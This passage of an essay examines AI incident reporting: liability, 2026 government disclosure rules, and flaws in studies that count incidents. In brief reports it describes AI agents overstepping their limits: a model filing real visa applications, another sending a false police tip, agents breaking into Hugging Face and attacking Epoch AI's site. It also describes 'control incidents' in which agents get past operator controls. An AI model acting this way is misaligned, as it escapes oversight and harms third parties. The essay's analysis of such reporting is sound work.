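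McGregor thinks this danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits awaiting the result. Families and other plaintiffs have also brought product liability cases against AI companies. Companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without requiring anyone to write the word "harm".

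His explanation for governments is political. Companies benefit along with everyone else when a government collects and distributes information about security flaws, and officials have done this for decades. But data on harmful products can increase what powerful companies owe in court, so they have a reason to resist. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to publish such data, and critics still contest that authority. Governments have no similar tradition of tracking the harms of software.

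He therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and move on to other harms once they have the staff and procedures. At the NIST workshop he also argued for going further because governments use a great deal of AI themselves and need to know when it fails. He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He is working with an organisation called Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

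The advice to companies is realistic, but it gives up much of the 2021 paper's purpose. If a company's lawyers reduce an incident to a list of requirements and keep the rest private, only its own engineers learn from the failure. Its competitors' engineers would still start from nothing, which was McGregor's original complaint.

McGregor also gives too little weight to legal compulsion. Airlines face lawsuits after crashes but report them anyway because the law requires it. Fear of liability explains well why AI companies don't volunteer their records, but not why legislators have demanded so little. To explain that, McGregor has to rely on his political argument. He acknowledges that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some reporting, but only of the most serious or safety-critical cases.

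### The autumn of 2026

A few months later, in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website. McGregor's account makes such a disclosure look unlikely. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form, and found the real one when the copy failed to load. Anthropic itself told the government about the incident.

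This is weaker evidence against McGregor than it first appears. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, which leaves little harm to sue over. In another case Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, the police heard about it in early October, and they publicly criticised the delay. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that candour hurts the company. Hoefer shares McGregor's worry that a frank report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when.

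The disclosures were voluntary, and existing law would not reliably have produced them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If a break-in at another company doesn't meet that threshold, very little of what the AI Incident Database collects would. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, points out that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

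GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses, including those that occur in training and testing. It also suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. This addresses the fear of lawsuits more directly than McGregor's call for a "blameless" culture like aviation's, because culture will not stop plaintiffs' lawyers from requesting documents.

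Members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333 in June 2026. According to McGregor, the bill would define the whole range of terms, from "vulnerability" to "adverse event", and start with voluntary measures that could lead to federal incident reporting. He welcomed it but expected a hard political fight over terms and thresholds.

The executive branch moved faster. After the visa disclosure, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. Developers can report incidents and near misses to the three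 agencies through the channels in that guidance.

McGregor's prediction looks good here, since two of the three agencies work on security and the guidance is voluntary. But the guidance doesn't fit neatly into his categories. In his NIST slides, a security incident is one in which the AI system is the target. The new federal term, "super intelligence control incident", describes an event in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, because an agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and gets past its operator's controls. The term excludes cases in which an outsider tricked the agent into it. The security agencies have therefore started with a kind of malfunction, which McGregor had put on the politically difficult side of his division.

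They may have managed this because their definition does not mention harm. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so an engineer can report one without admitting that anyone has grounds to sue. Many control incidents would not qualify for McGregor's archive, because its editors would treat a dangerous weakness that hurt nobody as an issue at most. Reports through the new channels also go to government agencies rather than a public collection.

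Some first-hand accounts reach the database by a less formal route. In mid-November 2026, only one of the five latest reports on its home page was a news story. Epoch AI, a research group, had published its own account of how AI agents attacked its website during another firm's safety tests. A Japanese city announced that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall on the day the service began. A New York medical school told patients that researchers had used their data without authorisation, and Slovenia's medical chamber warned about a fake video of a surgeon. Five reports are a tiny sample, and none came from the developer of the AI system involved. Still, the bus operator and the medical school were reporting on their own projects, because passengers and patients needed to know.

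## What can the records show about AI risk?

Some researchers read the database's incidents as case studies to learn how AI systems fail and what people do afterwards, and the records support this fairly well. Others count the incidents to find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The records are poorly suited to this because the number of incidents in the archive depends on many things besides how dangerous AI is.

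### Incidents as cases

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied whether developers worry about the failures that actually happen in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 people who build software on top of ready-made AI models, drew eight concerns from the interviews, and had 86 more developers rate each concern out of five. Two of the researchers then went through all 874 incidents in the database as of January 2025 and marked which concerns each illustrated.

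Unreliable models were the most common problem, appearing in 50.3% of incidents. Irresponsible or unintended use, such as an employer letting software dismiss staff without human review, appeared in 30.9%, yet developers rated it lowest of the eight problems. The researchers conclude that developers give it too little attention, but its score of 4.21 was only slightly below the 4.56 for the top concern, bad data in the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Bad data of that kind appeared in only 7.6% of incidents, but journalists can see a car run a red light and usually can't see what was in its training data, so the low figure doesn't mean that developers overrate the problem.

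*From Incidents to Insights* examines what happened after the harm in 962 incidents. Editors had tagged 48 of them as having a response, which was supposed to mean a public acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. Incidents in which one known organisation both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the archive but only 33% of those with responses, even though the responsible company was known. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the archive and 29% of those with responses.

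An unknown party cannot respond. This result arose because editors had also tagged other people's reactions. For example, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, 21 reports received the tag for covering parents, police and legislators. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official statements of the intended kind. The comparison therefore can't show that identifiable companies respond less often than unidentifiable ones, but it does show that knowing who was responsible seldom led to an official answer on the record. The New Jersey reports contain little about the software, but a researcher can use them to trace who demanded action and what they got.

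### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Simon Mylius, an affiliate researcher at MIT, developed a tool that uses a language model to read and classify incidents, which takes a long time by hand. The AI Incident Database describes the tool as a proof of concept. The model labels each incident by risk and cause, and rates its severity on five levels for each of 13 types of harm. The resulting site, MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents, whereas the hand-applied taxonomies covered less than a third of a smaller archive.

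MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that some labels will differ from what experts would agree on and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. It advises users to treat trends as indicative and check them against other evidence. Because the tracker's scale rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparison of the model with human reviewers, which used ten incident reports, too few to establish how often the model errs.

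Even if every incident were labeled perfectly, the trends would be hard to interpret. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by incapable or unreliable systems fell. Because shares add up to 100%, a large enough increase in deepfake scams would shrink the reliability share even if reliability failures were becoming more common, so the decline does not establish that AI became more reliable.

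### Why a count is not a risk

The number of incidents on record is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harmful event is reported and indexed

Exposure is how much opportunity a system has to cause harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Only the middle term measures how dangerous a system is, and nobody can work it out from the count alone.

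The number of recorded injuries can rise even as the injury rate falls. In an invented example, a fleet of delivery robots travels 10 million miles in its first year and injures 10 people per million miles, for a total of 100 injuries. The database records 10% of them, or 10 injuries. The next year, the fleet travels 40 million miles and the injury rate halves to 5 per million, for a total of 200 injuries. Journalists have taken an interest in the robots by then, so 15% of the injuries reach the database. That makes 30 records, three times as many as in the first year.

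*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the third term into six steps. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record of it. The record has to reach a person willing to report it, the database has to pick up that report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half the remaining events were lost at each step, fewer than 2% would reach the archive.

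The losses are also uneven. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States passes every step easily, but if a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, perhaps nobody will ever identify the pattern. Atherton told Time that worldwide reporting captures only "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

The number of reports per incident is no better a gauge, though McGregor expected in 2021 that it would roughly indicate public interest. A single person often submits most of the reports on an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one prolific submitter said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

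### Other collections have the same problem

A bigger collection does not help much. The OECD's automated monitor, which uses language models to identify news stories about incidents or hazards, is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues point out that part of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an event can become a new entry.

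The monitor also includes general stories as events. One entry, OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), covers $893 million of losses in the United States, £1.28 billion of fraud in the United Kingdom and online gambling fraud in Africa. Mengesha's team searched the monitor for American cases linking chatbots to self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. Three individual cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories.

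The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works more like McGregor's archive. The public submits events, editors review them, and the material comes mainly from news and trade media. All three collections therefore depend heavily on journalists. A rise in recorded incidents across all three may simply reflect the same increase in press coverage.

### A test against California's collision reports

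Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the database can be checked against better data. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, compares these reports with the database. The paper's full dataset has 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, but the comparison with California's collisions starts in January 2019.

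The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The team also drew on epidemiology to define six phases for a type of harm, from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control. They used a set of rules to assign each month one phase based on the database and one based on California's reports. The two phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance was achieved, is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

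The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The percentages fit 85 months, so the dates are probably wrong. If the extra months came after February 2025, when the incident data end, they would have appeared to have no incidents, which would have lowered the agreement.

The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the counts for more than half of the months could not have matched. The 75 incidents also include events outside California and events involving Tesla cars whose drivers were responsible for supervising them. The weak match therefore reflects a difference in scope as well as the habits of the press.

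The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company, is more persuasive than the overall figures. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In California's data, its monthly collisions fell from between six and eight to nearly zero, but the database's measure of risk rose slightly at the same time. The team attributes the rise to a burst of media coverage.

Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no real trend, a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The team nonetheless suggests that the number of incidents is explained by growing use rather than growing danger. That may be right, but these data don't establish it, especially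 since the mileage covers only California while the incidents include some from elsewhere.

### Can experts do better?

The team argues that, despite its own poor result, experts who know the industry can still draw sound conclusions from the records. To demonstrate this, it set aside the Tesla incidents, focused on California and read the reports. It identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival, which it dated from a crash in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. It noted that these events matched two important shifts in the collision data.

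The demonstration was not blind, because the people reading the records had already analysed the collision reports and worked from a chart that plots both series together. The paper describes no independent panel. The match is also loose, since the nearest shifts in the collision data came in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months before the respective events. A fair test would have outside experts write down their conclusions from the records alone before comparing them with California's data.

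More fundamentally, the team assumed that companies would rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on miles driven. This assumes an answer to whether the cars are getting more dangerous. The team acknowledges that its reasoning identified changes in where and how widely companies operated rather than changes in underlying risk. Incident reports do seem useful for identifying those operational changes, but the paper claims much more when it concludes that a knowledgeable person can make "grounded declarations of incident risk".

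### Deepfakes and a "study"

The second half of the paper covers deepfakes, which have no official count to check the results against. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and adjusted the monthly numbers for exposure and for media attention, which they measured by Google searches. Using a program that detects sudden shifts, they found that the adjusted level jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months.

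Their measure of exposure is weak. It counts the stars (similar to bookmarks) that users gave eight open-source deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars counting for less. Stars show interest in the code, but they don't measure how many fakes people made, and they miss people who use a paid voice-cloning service or a phone app.

The team links the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Both appeared on GitHub in mid-2023, more than a year after the March 2022 break, so they could not have caused it. Their release fits better with the raw counts, which surged in 2023. The date of the break is also uncertain, because when the team reran the analysis as a check, apparently with the same settings, the main break fell in September 2021.

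The choice of phase label also matters. Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 is "endemic and mitigated", meaning that the harm persists but countermeasures are containing it. The main text instead calls it "endemic and unmitigated", on the grounds that nobody has shown an outside intervention to reduce the risk at a structural level. Yet the paper also credits a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a significant reduction. A finer division of the same data labels the last eight months "rare and mitigated", although they had 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the dataset, because stars had grown so quickly that the adjusted risk looked ordinary. The safest finding is that recorded deepfake incidents rose from less than one a month before 2022 to about thirteen a month in 2025.

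Newspapers have drawn bolder conclusions from much less analysis. In early 2026 Atherton wrote in one of his regular roundups on the database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". TechCentral.ie also used the word "study" in its headline, *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026). The Irish Examiner ran the same article under a more accurate headline, *AI experts say deepfakes now at 'industrial' scale*.

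Atherton's post described more than a dozen recent examples, including a fake video of Western Australia's premier promoting an investment scheme. These examples show that the fraud takes many forms and crosses borders, but they can't show its scale because an editor chose them from events that had already attracted attention. Abraham and colleagues see the episode as a sign that the public wants such statements and that whoever makes them is responsible for getting them right.

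### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by estimating the trend in harm and the trend in exposure separately, from whatever public sources exist. If exposure and harm per unit of exposure are both growing, they call the risk "escalating". If exposure is growing but harm per unit is falling, the risk is "mitigating". If exposure is shrinking, the risk is "concentrating" when harm per unit is rising and "receding" when it is falling. If they can't determine the direction from the data, they call the risk "unclassifiable".

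Their main case concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The team compared 2024 with 2025 by the number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

The database was meant to supply a minimum count of harms. A language model found two matching records for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general accounts. Nearly all of the total came from two of the general accounts. One was a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Neither counts harmful conversations, so the total is not a reliable minimum.

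The main estimate hardly depends on these records. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this share to all American chatbot users and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The team also inferred from OpenAI's published tests of difficult conversations of this kind that its models' replies were undesirable about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. Multiplying the number of conversations by these rates gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

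Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell to roughly 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper prints this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped. The team classified this as "mitigating", with medium confidence, even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. A simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The weights depend on the team's rough judgement that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5.

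The estimated improvement is based entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Because the tests used difficult conversations, the estimates of harmful replies in ordinary use are probably too high. The team also had to assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. That assumption is doubtful for companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, and most of the high-profile suicide cases involved teenagers.

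The method works better for self-driving cars. Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes, and the number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The team estimated that miles driven grew faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from around 9.4 to 5.4. "Mitigating" received a weight of 91%. The mileage is partly guesswork based on company announcements and industry estimates, but the crash figures, which did not come from the AI Incident Database, are much more reliable than anything in the chatbot case.

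The 21 matching records of deepfake investment scams in the United States for 2025 could represent anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. Nobody knows how many scam attempts people faced, so the team declined to classify the trend. Abraham and colleagues asked a broader question about deepfakes with no better measure of exposure, and they would have done better to decline too.
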